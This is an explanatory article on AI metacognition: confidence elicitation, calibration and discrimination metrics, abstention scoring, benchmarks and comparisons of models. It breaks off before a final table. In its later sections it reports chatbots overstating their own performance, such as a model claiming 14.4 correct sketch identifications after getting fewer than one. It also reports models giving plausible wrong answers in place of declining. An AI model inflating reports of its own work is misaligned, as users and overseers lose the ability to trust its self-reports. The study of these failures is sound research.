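# Can AI systems know the limits of their own competence, and do new situations require it?

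## What would it mean for an AI system to know its limits?

An AI system knows the limits of its competence to the extent that it can tell, before or after acting, which answers and tasks it gets right. Psychologists call this ability metacognition in people, and AI researchers have borrowed the word and many of the experiments to study language models, the systems that write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two questions are whether present systems have this ability and whether a system without it can work reliably in situations unlike those it learned from. Answering the first doesn't settle the second, because a system might judge itself well on ordinary questions and badly on strange ones, and a system that can't assess itself might still be safe to use if a person checks its work.

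Suppose someone asks a language model for the date of birth of a minor nineteenth-century botanist, and the model replies "14 March 1861". Estimating whether that date is right is a separate task from producing it, and the estimate could be 90% or 5% for the same date. The model might then state the date flatly, add a warning, look the botanist up or decline to answer. This response doesn't have to depend on an estimate. A model could put the chance at 5% and still state the date flatly, and a model instructed to decline every question about birthdays would behave cautiously without estimating anything.

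The psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "metacognition", which *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) defines in the usual way, as cognition about cognition. The standard account of its parts comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides thinking into an object level, where remembering and reasoning happen, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. In monitoring, information from the object level updates the meta-level's model. In control, the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops something at the object level. In the botanist's case, the estimate is monitoring, and the decision to look the botanist up because the estimate is low is control. From here on, "metacognition" means both assessing one's own thinking or abilities and using that assessment to decide what to do.

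Control can only be as good as the monitoring behind it. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students could study each item on a list for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49%, because they had misjudged when to stop. Nelson and Narens also separate prospective judgments, about a future performance, from retrospective ones, about an answer already given. The difference hardly matters when the question is someone's birthday, but it matters more for an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with software tools), since only a prospective judgment can keep the agent from starting a task it will fail.

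AI researchers use the word "metacognition" more loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on large language models, found no agreed definition. Many of the papers it covers apply the term to any routine in which a model reviews and revises its own output. Such a routine may well improve the answers without producing an estimate of whether they are right. Researchers have also paid less attention to control than to monitoring. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) applies the two-level scheme to AI and finds plenty of work on detecting errors, but very little on how a system should ration its effort or decide that a problem is not worth pursuing.

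A system can also know different things about its limits. It might know whether it knows a fact, such as the botanist's birthday. It might know whether it can complete a task, such as repairing a fault in a large program, where success depends on steps it has not yet taken and files it has not yet opened. And it might know that the present case is unlike those it learned from. People easily mistake unfamiliarity for incompetence. A model has probably never met a particular pair of twelve-digit numbers, yet with a calculator it will add them correctly. People can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Nelson and Narens mention people who hear the familiar question "What is the capital of Australia?", wrongly think of Sydney, and feel that they know the answer.

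### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that an AI system knows its limits can be modest or ambitious. In the modest version, the system's confidence tracks its success. For example, when asked for people's birthdays, it is right more often about dates it gives 80% confidence than about dates it gives 20%. (Researchers measure separately whether the percentages are accurate and whether they distinguish right answers from wrong ones.) A model could meet this standard just by learning that obscure people's birthdays are hard for everyone.

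A more demanding version is that the system's confidence tracks its own success in particular. For example, only one of two models might have had the botanist's obituary in its training text. If both have individuated metacognition, meaning self-assessment specific to each system, their confidence will differ exactly where their knowledge does. Neither model needs to look inward for this, because a model could have learned from a record of its past scores that it does badly on questions about botanists. Anyone else who read that record could make the same prediction.

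In a more ambitious sense, a system knows its limits if it gets its confidence from access to its own internal states. When it gives a date, its confidence estimate would have to depend on something in the process that produced the date, perhaps the strength of the stored association.

Even in people, these versions are hard to distinguish. Nelson and Narens report two experiments on whether people have "privileged access" to their own memories. One person, the Target, answered general-knowledge questions until they had missed 15, then ranked those 15 by how likely the right answer was to look familiar in a multiple-choice test. An Observer, who had watched the Target's face, pauses and wrong guesses, ranked the same questions on the Target's behalf, as did a Judge who had seen none of this. The Target predicted the later test better than the Judge did, which suggests that people have some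 information of their own beyond a general sense of which questions are hard. But the Observer's predictions fell between the two and were not significantly worse than the Target's, so it is unclear how much of the Target's advantage required looking inward.

General knowledge of which questions are hard can also predict people's performance better than their own predictions do. In another study that Nelson and Narens describe, people's predictions about their own memory had a correlation of 0.28 with their later results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. The correlation was only 0.12 for their peers' averaged predictions, but 0.38 for a table of how often people in general recalled each answer. An AI system could thus have real knowledge of itself and still predict its own performance less accurately than a list of difficult questions would.

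### What a declined trial can show

Animals cannot report their confidence in words, so experimenters let them decline a trial instead. In the first such study, published in 1995, J. D. Smith and colleagues had a bottlenosed dolphin press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. The dolphin could also press a third paddle to decline the trial and move on to an easy one (Smith et al., 2019). It used the third paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 Hz, where its hearing was least reliable.

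The dolphin's presses may not show that it knows when it does not know, because many other mechanisms would produce the same presses, as Hampton points out in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*. The dolphin may have learned that tones in a certain range seldom lead to a reward. It may have used its own hesitation as the cue, since it visibly wavered on hard trials. Or it may have pressed the third paddle because, on a hard trial, neither of the other responses was strong enough to happen first. Hampton calls such mechanisms public, because they rely only on things an onlooker could observe, and contrasts them with private mechanisms, which depend on access to one's own mental states.

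The public mechanisms differ in how strong a claim they support. A rule about tones identifies which trials are hard, so it supports the modest version. A reaction to the dolphin's own hesitation would be specific to that dolphin, though any observer could time the hesitation with a stopwatch. If the dolphin pressed the paddle by default, it made no estimate of its chances.

A later experiment (Hampton, 2001) ruled out most of these explanations. A rhesus monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test before the test pictures appeared. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining the test guaranteed a less preferred one. On some trials the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on those they had to take, and they declined more often after long delays. When the experimenter showed no picture at the start, they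 overwhelmingly declined. With no test on the screen, the monkeys had nothing to hesitate over and no competing response, and the new conditions made a learned rule about particular pictures unlikely. Hampton tentatively concluded, by elimination, that introspection was the most likely explanation. Hampton (2019) argues more firmly that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive and that some of this appears to rest on introspection.

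Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, object on different grounds. They accept that the animals make flexible decisions and do not attribute the results to simple association. But they argue that metacognition has to be *about* one's own thinking, and that one process can monitor or steer another without representing it, as attention steers perception. On their account, a monkey facing a hard choice expects a poor outcome from either answer, so it prefers the safe option. It acts on its uncertainty but need not have any thought about being uncertain. They cite evidence that capuchin monkeys made little sensible use of the opt-out when a guess had a 50% chance of success, but began to use it when six options cut the odds below 20%. They interpret this as a response to risk. They also cite a study of human adults in which skill at opting out had almost no correlation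 with the accuracy of spoken confidence, as one would expect if the two tasks draw on different abilities.

The capuchin result fits their account, but an animal that did monitor its own uncertainty would also have more reason to opt out when guessing is less rewarding. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that the human result could also mean there are two separate kinds of metacognition. Proust (2019) defends roughly this position, describing a "procedural" metacognition in which an agent reliably monitors its own cognitive activity without representing its mental states as mental states. Subias and colleagues describe monkeys with impairments in part of the prefrontal cortex whose judgments about their memory or perception did not match the memory or perception itself, so that they knew something but behaved as if they did not. This is a problem for the view that opting out simply expresses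 the underlying uncertainty, though damage to the weighing of risks might produce much the same behavior. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, while how far they are aware of doing so remains in dispute.

Whether a system relies on learned cues or responds to its own uncertainty matters once the cues change, even if we only want it to decline the trials it would fail. If an experimenter moved a task from tones near 2,100 Hz to tones near 3,100 Hz, a dolphin with a rule about the original tones would have to learn a new one, while a dolphin that responded to its own uncertainty could carry on as before.

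### What makes a situation new

AI researchers call it distribution shift when the cases a system meets in use differ from those in its training. A program that pays a company's invoices could encounter several kinds. It may face a familiar task with unusual inputs, such as a crooked photograph of a handwritten invoice. It may face a new combination of familiar parts, such as a partial refund in a foreign currency when it has only handled the two separately, and have to work out which day's exchange rate applies. A rule may change while the invoices look the same, as when the government raises the sales tax. Or something may happen that nobody planned for, such as a supplier splitting into two companies that both claim the same debt, when the program has no procedure for deciding whom the company owes.

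*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) makes similar distinctions in explaining why some problems can't be solved by calculation. A situation may be far outside past experience, the process behind it may change over time, or nobody may be able to list all the possible outcomes. The paper argues that in each case there is no way to assign probabilities to what might happen.

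A system can assess its own competence more easily in some of these cases than in others. The crooked photograph looks different from the training examples, so a system could in principle detect the difference. The new combination is harder to notice because each part of it looks ordinary. The tax change doesn't alter the invoice, so a program that judged its competence by how familiar the input looked would be confidently wrong until someone outside complained. With the two suppliers, the list of options is incomplete, and 95% confidence in "pay" over "reject" doesn't account for the missing option.

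### Where a language model's confidence can come from

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces the botanist's birthday this way, a few tokens at a time. If the model learned nothing about the botanist in training, it can still produce a date, because some dates are more probable than others after the words "date of birth:".

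Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in several ways. They can use the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, although these also drop when the probability is split between two wordings of the same answer, such as "14 March" and "March 14". They can ask the model for a percentage, which it generates token by token, the same way it generated the answer. They can ask the same question twenty times and count how often the model gives the same answer, but this measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will score perfectly. Or they can train a small second program to predict whether the answer will be right from the numbers inside the model as it works. Shakarian describes other sources of error signals, including rival models that learned the same task, critique models that comment on the output, and checks of the output against known rules.

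Each of these is ambiguous in the same way as the dolphin's behavior. A model that puts its answer about the botanist at 20% may be reacting to the rarity of the name, much as the dolphin may have reacted to the pitch of the tone. "I don't know" may be the most probable continuation only because no single date stands out, just as the dolphin may have pressed the paddle by default. Even the second program, which reads the model's internal states, may be detecting how obscure the botanist is. If it does detect something about the answer itself, the model may still not use that information when it generates its response.

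## How is a system's knowledge of its limits measured?

Researchers measure how well a system knows its limits by comparing how confident it was on each question with whether it answered correctly. They can check the answers against an answer key. Confidence is harder to determine, because the four ways of estimating it in a language model can disagree.

### Getting a confidence out of a model

The easiest way is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot and any kind of answer, but many answers get the same rating. In a study by Dai that Liu and colleagues describe, more than 75% of the responses clustered on just three values. The ratings became more informative when Dai had the same models use a scale from 0 to 20.

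Researchers who prefer token probabilities can get around the problem of one answer with several wordings. They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, do this with the model's logits, the raw scores that it gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. If *z* is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", the confidence is

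$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal logits give a confidence of 50%, and a lead *z* of 2 for "True" gives 88%. These confidences may be consistently too high or too low, so Terven and colleagues took 500 questions with known answers and replaced *z* with *αz + β*, choosing *α* and *β* to fit the results. This correction stretches or shifts the scale, but as long as *α* is positive, it doesn't change which of two answers has the higher confidence.

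Measuring answer consistency requires no access to the model's probabilities, and consistency is easy to count for short answers such as dates. For longer answers, Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Both measures depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At the lowest temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so it would look certain of all its answers.

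Researchers call the small program that reads a model's internal numbers a probe. In its simplest form, a probe takes the list of numbers *h* in one layer of the model, multiplies each by a weight from a list *w*, adds a constant *b* and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers fit a probe's weights to questions that the model has already got right or wrong. The probe can read the model's state as soon as the question ends, so it can give a confidence before the model starts to answer. But it requires access to the model's internals, and weights that suit trivia questions may not suit medical ones. Terven and colleagues built a similar but larger system by training a modified copy of their model solely to judge whether an answer is correct, using 8,000 of the original model's answers, each labeled right or wrong.

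The confidence a model states when asked may have no bearing on what it does next. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon therefore suggests inferring confidence from wagers, much as economists infer people's preferences from what they buy. Suppose a model that takes a bet gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 4 points for a wrong one. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of being right is above 80%, so accepting it implies at least that much confidence. This inference assumes that the model tries to maximize its expected points, regardless of risk. As with the capuchins that seldom opted out, an odd pattern of bets could come from the model's attitude to risk instead of its confidence.

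### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two systems answer the same ten questions, and each gets seven right. System A gives every answer 70% confidence. System B gives 95% confidence to its seven right answers and 75% to its three wrong ones.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

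$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where bin *b* holds *n_b* of the *N* answers. System A has a single bin in which confidence and success are both 70%, so its error is 0. System B has a gap of 0.05 on seven answers and a gap of 0.75 on three, which makes 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.26. Its overconfidence is smaller, at 0.19 (an average confidence of 89% minus a success rate of 70%), because B is slightly underconfident when right, and this partly cancels its overconfidence when wrong. If a researcher had put all ten of B's answers in one wide bin, the calibration error would also have come out at 0.19, so calibration errors from studies with different bins aren't strictly comparable.

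Discrimination is a matter of order. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. All of A's pairs are ties, so A scores 0.5, the same as chance. B orders all 21 pairs correctly, so it scores 1.

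The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the result, where the result *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average confidence | 70% | 89% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.26 |
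| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish any of its errors from its correct answers. System B is overconfident, yet discarding every answer it gives with less than 90% confidence removes all three of its errors. B also has the better Brier score, which illustrates a warning from Terven and colleagues that an improvement in this score doesn't by itself show better calibration.

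B's fault is also easier to correct. Someone with a record of B's past results could read its "95%" as 100% and its "75%" as 0%, and B would then score perfectly on every measure in the table. This wouldn't help A, because A gives the same number to everything. Still, a user without that record would be worse off with B. They might well act on a wrong answer that B rated at 75%, and they would have no way of knowing that the safe cut-off was 90% rather than 70%.

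In practice a cut-off trades the number of answers against their quality. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With *C* correct answers and *E* errors among *N* questions,

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{C + E}{N}, \qquad \text{Risk} = \frac{E}{C + E}$$

With a cut-off of 90%, B has a coverage of 0.7 and a risk of 0. With a cut-off of 70% or lower, it answers everything and its risk rises to 0.3. Researchers can try every cut-off and plot a curve of risk against coverage. A hospital and a quiz team could then choose different points on that curve. A has no such curve because it can only answer all ten questions, at a risk of 0.3, or none of them.

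### Scoring refusals

Most well-known tests give no credit for declining to answer. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) finds this in all four of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that have dominated comparisons between models. On the four-option multiple-choice ones, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an equally knowledgeable model that declines when it doesn't know the answer, and developers who train on such scores reward guessing. Ravikumar proposes counting right, wrong and declined answers separately. The count should leave out refusals made for safety reasons, since refusing to explain how to make a poison doesn't indicate a gap in knowledge.

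A single score can combine the three outcomes if it charges for mistakes. In the rule that Terven and colleagues use, the experimenter picks a threshold *t* between 0 and 1 and includes it in the prompt. A right answer then earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*, and declining earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

$$p(1 - t) - (1 - p)\,t = p - t$$

so it pays to answer exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake costs 0.85, so one mistake cancels nearly six right answers. The average score over a whole test is

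$$U_t = \frac{(1 - t)\,C - t\,E}{N}$$

Systems A and B can take the same test if each answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold:

| Threshold *t* | System A answers | A's score | System B answers | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | all ten | 0.20 | all ten | 0.20 |
| 0.72 | none | 0 | all ten | −0.02 |
| 0.80 | none | 0 | seven | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | none | 0 | seven | 0.07 |

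At a confidence threshold of 0.50, the systems tie. At 0.72, A does slightly better because its accurate 70% confidence keeps it from answering, while B's inflated 75% lets it answer. At 0.80, B does much better. A researcher who reported only one threshold could therefore make either system look better, or make them look equal.

For this reason, Kalai and colleagues (2026, summarized by Ravikumar) propose that evaluators state a confidence target openly and check how a model behaves across several targets. A simpler design uses a fixed penalty. Ravikumar cites an index by Jackson and colleagues (2025) in which a wrong answer cancels a right one, and only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero. A model scores above zero if it gives more right answers than wrong ones, so the result depends partly on how hard the questions were and how readily the models guessed. It is little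 help in predicting how the same models would behave if the penalty for a mistake were ten times larger.

These scores depend on control as well as monitoring, so a model that has excellent confidence estimates but ignores the threshold can score as poorly as a model that has no such estimates. To tell these models apart, a researcher has to measure confidence separately and compare it with each model's choices.

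### Separating self-assessment from ability

Most of these measures tend to improve when a system simply gets better at its task. A system that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gives 99% confidence every time has a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.01, far better than A's 0.21, but like A it cannot identify which answer is wrong.

AUROC avoids this particular mistake, but ability affects it in a less obvious way, which signal detection theory helps to explain. Psychologists use this theory to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Suppose a system has to judge whether statements are true or false. Each statement produces some amount of evidence inside the system, which is higher on average for true statements than for false ones but varies from one statement to the next in a bell curve. The system says "true" when the evidence is above the midpoint. The distance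 between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and researchers can calculate it from the answers alone:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of true statements the system labels "true", and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements it labels "true". The function *z* (unrelated to the logits above) converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A system that labels 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones "true" has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

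Two systems can both assess themselves as well as possible, with confidence that exactly reflects how far the evidence lies from the midpoint, and still have different AUROCs. One with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66. One with a d′ of 3 is right 93% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.90. Both use all the information they have about their own reliability, but the more accurate system has more of it, because its rare mistakes happen almost entirely when the evidence is weak.

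To correct for this, researchers estimate a second quantity, meta-d′. It is the d′ that a perfect self-assessor would need for its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the system's confidence does. If the system with a d′ of 3 had an AUROC of only 0.80, its meta-d′ would be about 2, because a perfect self-assessor with a d′ of 2 has that AUROC. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ would then be about 0.67. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence captures all the evidence behind the answer, and a lower ratio means that some of the evidence is lost. The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance if a system detects a mistake after it has answered.

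AUROC and the ratio can rank models in exactly opposite orders, as they did in a study by Cacioli that Liu and colleagues describe. Cacioli concludes that people should prefer models with a high ratio wherever the use depends on confidence. This doesn't follow in general, because the ratio compares a system only with its own ability. Of the two perfect self-assessors above, the weaker one would have to decline about 96% of the statements to match the 7% error rate that the stronger one has when it answers everything. Even if the stronger system's ratio dropped to 0.67, most users would be better off with it. The ratio is suited to studying how well a system uses what it has, but a user deciding what to rely on needs the curve of risk against coverage.

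The ratio also seems to depend on how researchers measure a model's confidence. Liu and colleagues report ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 from a study that used token probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 from one that asked models to state their confidence as a number. The first study tested small open models and the second included leading commercial ones, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

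More seriously, the theory assumes a choice between a few fixed options. Liu and colleagues describe one group that had to convert multiple-choice questions into two-way choices before applying it. A question about the botanist's birthday has one right answer and thousands of wrong ones, so there is no false-alarm rate for calculating d′. The bell curves also fit badly, because a model that never read about the botanist has no faint signal to pick out. Some newer measures drop most of these assumptions and calculate how much information the confidence carries about whether the answer is right. But Liu and colleagues found no work that extends meta-d′ and its ratio to open-ended answers, which are most of what people ask chatbots for. AUROC can still be used for those answers, and its comparisons are fairest between systems with similar accuracy.

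### Common traps

Some tests are too small to support the conclusions drawn from them. Liu and colleagues mention that some favorable comparisons of language models with people are based on fewer than 50 examples. If a model gets 90% of 50 questions right, the test includes only five mistakes for it to recognize. An AUROC of 0.75 on such a test has a margin of error of about 0.2. Small samples also inflate calibration error, because chance gaps between confidence and success always add to it. A perfectly calibrated system that answered 100 questions, spread evenly over ten confidence bins, would typically show an error of around 0.1.

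Marking errors cause similar problems. An automatic marker that looks for an exact match may reject "March 14th, 1861" because the answer key has "14 March 1861". Terven and colleagues had people review a sample of their results for this reason. The answer key can also be wrong. Ravikumar cites a check of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that found errors in 6.49% of its questions and in 57% of those on virology. If a system were right on 95% of the sound questions, the faulty ones could account for half of its apparent mistakes, and its justified confidence on them would count as overconfidence.

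Small changes in wording can also change the results, as they did with Dai's two rating scales. As zxsimon points out, a score from one prompt reflects both what the model can do and how well that prompt elicits it. A careful tester would therefore use many prompts and report the spread, which zxsimon acknowledges the post's benchmark doesn't do.

Prospective judgments are hard to measure in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they reply. Suppose a researcher asks one of these models whether it could solve a certain equation, and tells it not to solve it yet. The model may solve the equation in its working anyway, check the result and then reply that it is 98% confident. The researcher would record this as a prospective judgment, although it is retrospective. The model couldn't finish a two-day job before deciding whether to accept it, so the test would exaggerate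 how well it can choose jobs. Switching off the working prevents this, but the researcher is then testing a different system from the one that people use. Tasks too long to finish within the reply avoid both problems, but they cost far more to run.

### Google DeepMind's framework and the tests that followed

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (March 2026) propose a common way to test abilities like this one. They divide human cognition into ten faculties, including metacognition, so that evaluators can judge how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they link to matching the full range of human abilities. Metacognition includes monitoring, control and metacognitive knowledge, which is a standing knowledge of one's own abilities, limits and habits. Monitoring includes calibrated confidence, noticing errors,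 judging how well one has learned something, and remembering where information came from. Most of the measures above deal only with calibrated confidence.

Burnell and colleagues also set conditions for a good test. The questions should be kept private so that they don't appear in any model's training data, and an independent party should check both the questions and the results. A broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education should take the same test with the same instructions and tools, and the system should be scored by where it ranks among them. They recommend testing whole systems, including any built-in tools. This matters for self-assessment because a model that can search the web has different limits from the same model without search. They deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it, so a high score would not show whether the system drew on its own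 internal states or on public cues, as the dolphin may have done. It also would not show whether the confidence was specific to that system. Testing that requires comparing several models on the same questions.

They say existing benchmarks leave large gaps in testing metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the company's announcement of the framework, lists these four and executive functions, such as planning, as the abilities "where the evaluation gap is the largest". The announcement came with a month-long public competition to fill the gaps, held on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The competition offered $200,000 in prizes and had a separate track for metacognition.

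The competition produced several new tests of uneven quality. GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognize their own uncertainty, won one of the four grand prizes, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. That article, an opinion piece mostly about complaints that an AI wrote another winning entry, gives no results for GAUGE. zxsimon entered both the metacognition and executive functions tracks, and won a prize in the latter with a set of turn-based strategy games.

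Another entry in the metacognition track, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), tested seven models on 100 items each, in three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58, and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B came last with 0.30. The spread between models was larger than chance would explain, but a score of 0.58 on a new composite scale means little without human scores for comparison. Several newer generations of models have appeared since April, so these results don't show what the strongest systems can do now. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) presents a test, also published on Kaggle, that breaks the match between confidence and correctness into five parts. Its subtitle includes the caution that it is "not a validated metacognition scale", which would also apply to most tests in this area.

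*AwarenessBench* (2026) tests monitoring without relying on stated confidence. It has 200 questions that require reasoning, and the model must identify which conditions in each problem were relevant to the solution. The benchmark counts a model as failing to monitor its own reasoning if it solves the problem but picks the wrong conditions. A correct choice of conditions is harder to interpret, because a model could work out which ones matter by rereading the problem, without keeping track of what it had used to solve it.

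In November 2026 Google DeepMind released another benchmark, a set of 544 prompts that test the reliability of language models (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the aim is to see whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time rather than just once. The benchmark therefore measures accuracy and consistency rather than a model's knowledge of its limits. A model could get a perfect score without ever estimating its chance of being wrong, and a model that often failed would do badly even if it always knew when it had failed.

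## Do systems that answer better also know their limits better?

Systems that answer better don't necessarily know their limits better. Language models answer far more questions correctly than they did a few years ago, but some researchers suspect that their knowledge of their own limits hasn't kept up. This could mean that the models are as overconfident as before, that their confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, or that they don't decline more often when they should. Any of these can be true without the others.

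Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer 90% confidence. Its successor answers 90 correctly and also gives every answer 90% confidence. Overconfidence has fallen from 30 points to zero, but the successor is no better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones, so its AUROC, like System A's, is still 0.5. If the developer then trained it to decline a tenth of all questions at random, its abstention rate would rise, but its discrimination would not change.

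Overconfidence tends to shrink as models improve, but it returns when the questions get harder. Studies conflict on whether the confidence of better models also separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably, and one direct comparison of large and small models found no gain from size. Until about 2025, models declined to answer less often as they became more capable, but some of the newest decline far more often.

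### Early results

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that larger language models were better calibrated than smaller ones on multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence using the models' token probabilities. They also introduced the method that Terven and colleagues later used, which asks a model whether its own answer is true or false.

Two years later, Zhou and colleagues reported a less encouraging trend in *Nature* after comparing older and newer models from several families, including OpenAI's GPT models. Larger models and those with more training in following instructions gave more right answers. But they also avoided fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model had not answered. People checking the answers often missed mistakes on difficult questions.

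These findings are compatible. Kadavath and colleagues measured monitoring through probabilities that a chatbot's users never see, while Zhou and colleagues measured what the models did. The older models didn't necessarily know their limits better, because Zhou and colleagues also counted evasive or irrelevant replies as avoidance.

### Overconfidence returns when questions get harder

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. Most of this overconfidence came from the harder sets, such as logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where the models averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, every model except the smallest was consistently underconfident.

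Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise simply because confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Suppose a model is 75% confident on questions of average difficulty and gets 75% of them right, but its confidence changes only half as much as its success rate when questions get harder or easier. On a hard test where it gets 55% right, it will be 65% confident, which is 10 points too high, and on an easy test where it gets 95% right, it will be 85% confident, which is 10 points too low.

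Trends in overconfidence are hard to interpret because any fixed test becomes easier for models as they improve, so their overconfidence on it shrinks even if their self-assessment hasn't changed. The overconfidence returns when researchers write a harder test. Similarly, Liu and colleagues report that small models are generally overconfident on all kinds of tasks, while large models are overconfident mainly on difficult ones.

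To get around this problem, Michael and colleagues built a test on which almost all the models perform equally well. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the person's age at death, then gives the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from US government life tables. Even a perfect guesser would average only 56.8%, because nobody can predict a death exactly.

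| | Reasoning models | Other chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |

The reasoning models were barely better at guessing, but they were much better at judging how likely their guesses were to be right. The two groups' confidence also responded differently to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, was about equally confident however narrow the range was, while the confidence of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, followed the difficulty almost exactly.

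This is good evidence that overconfidence can shrink without a gain in performance. But the test concerns uncertainty about the world, which is the same for everyone. A model that had memorized the life tables could calculate the right confidence and might still be unable to tell whether it had learned the botanist's birthday.

Failing to learn from one's own attempts is another sign of poor self-assessment. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared people with four chatbots on tasks that included trivia, predicting football games and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Each participant estimated their score before and after the task. Both people and chatbots tended to predict scores that were too high. Bittel explains in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that people then partly corrected themselves, so someone who had predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically guess 16 afterwards.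 The chatbots did not, and if anything became more overconfident. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches and identified fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4.

Gemini's result is extreme. On the same task, ChatGPT identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did. The football results also differed in an early version of the work, the poster *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024). There, ChatGPT's average confidence was close to its success rate, while people were slightly underconfident. People and chatbots were both poor at telling which of their predictions would come true, with correlations between confidence and success of only 0.05 to 0.24.

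Cash and colleagues collected their data over two years and found that successive versions of the chatbots were overconfident. This suggests ordinary updates did not remove the problem, though all of these versions are now old. Prasad and Nguyen, whose work Liu and colleagues describe, found a related problem in debates that only one side could win. Models on both sides gave themselves high chances of winning and became more certain as the debate went on.

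### Larger models don't clearly discriminate better

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) is the most direct test of how model size affects discrimination. It compared five models, from Ministral-3-3B, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; MMLU, which covers academic subjects; and MedMCQA, which contains medical entrance exam questions.

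Kapikiran and colleagues tried nine ways of getting a confidence score from each model. Two used only the token probabilities of the answer. Most of the others asked the model to judge its own answers, either alone or against other answers it had produced. For example, when they asked GPT-4.1 which US state produces the most peaches, it gave the correct answer, California, three times and Georgia once. It then gave each California answer at least a 98% chance of being right and the Georgia answer 42%.

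This table gives each model's best accuracy and best AUROC on each set of questions:

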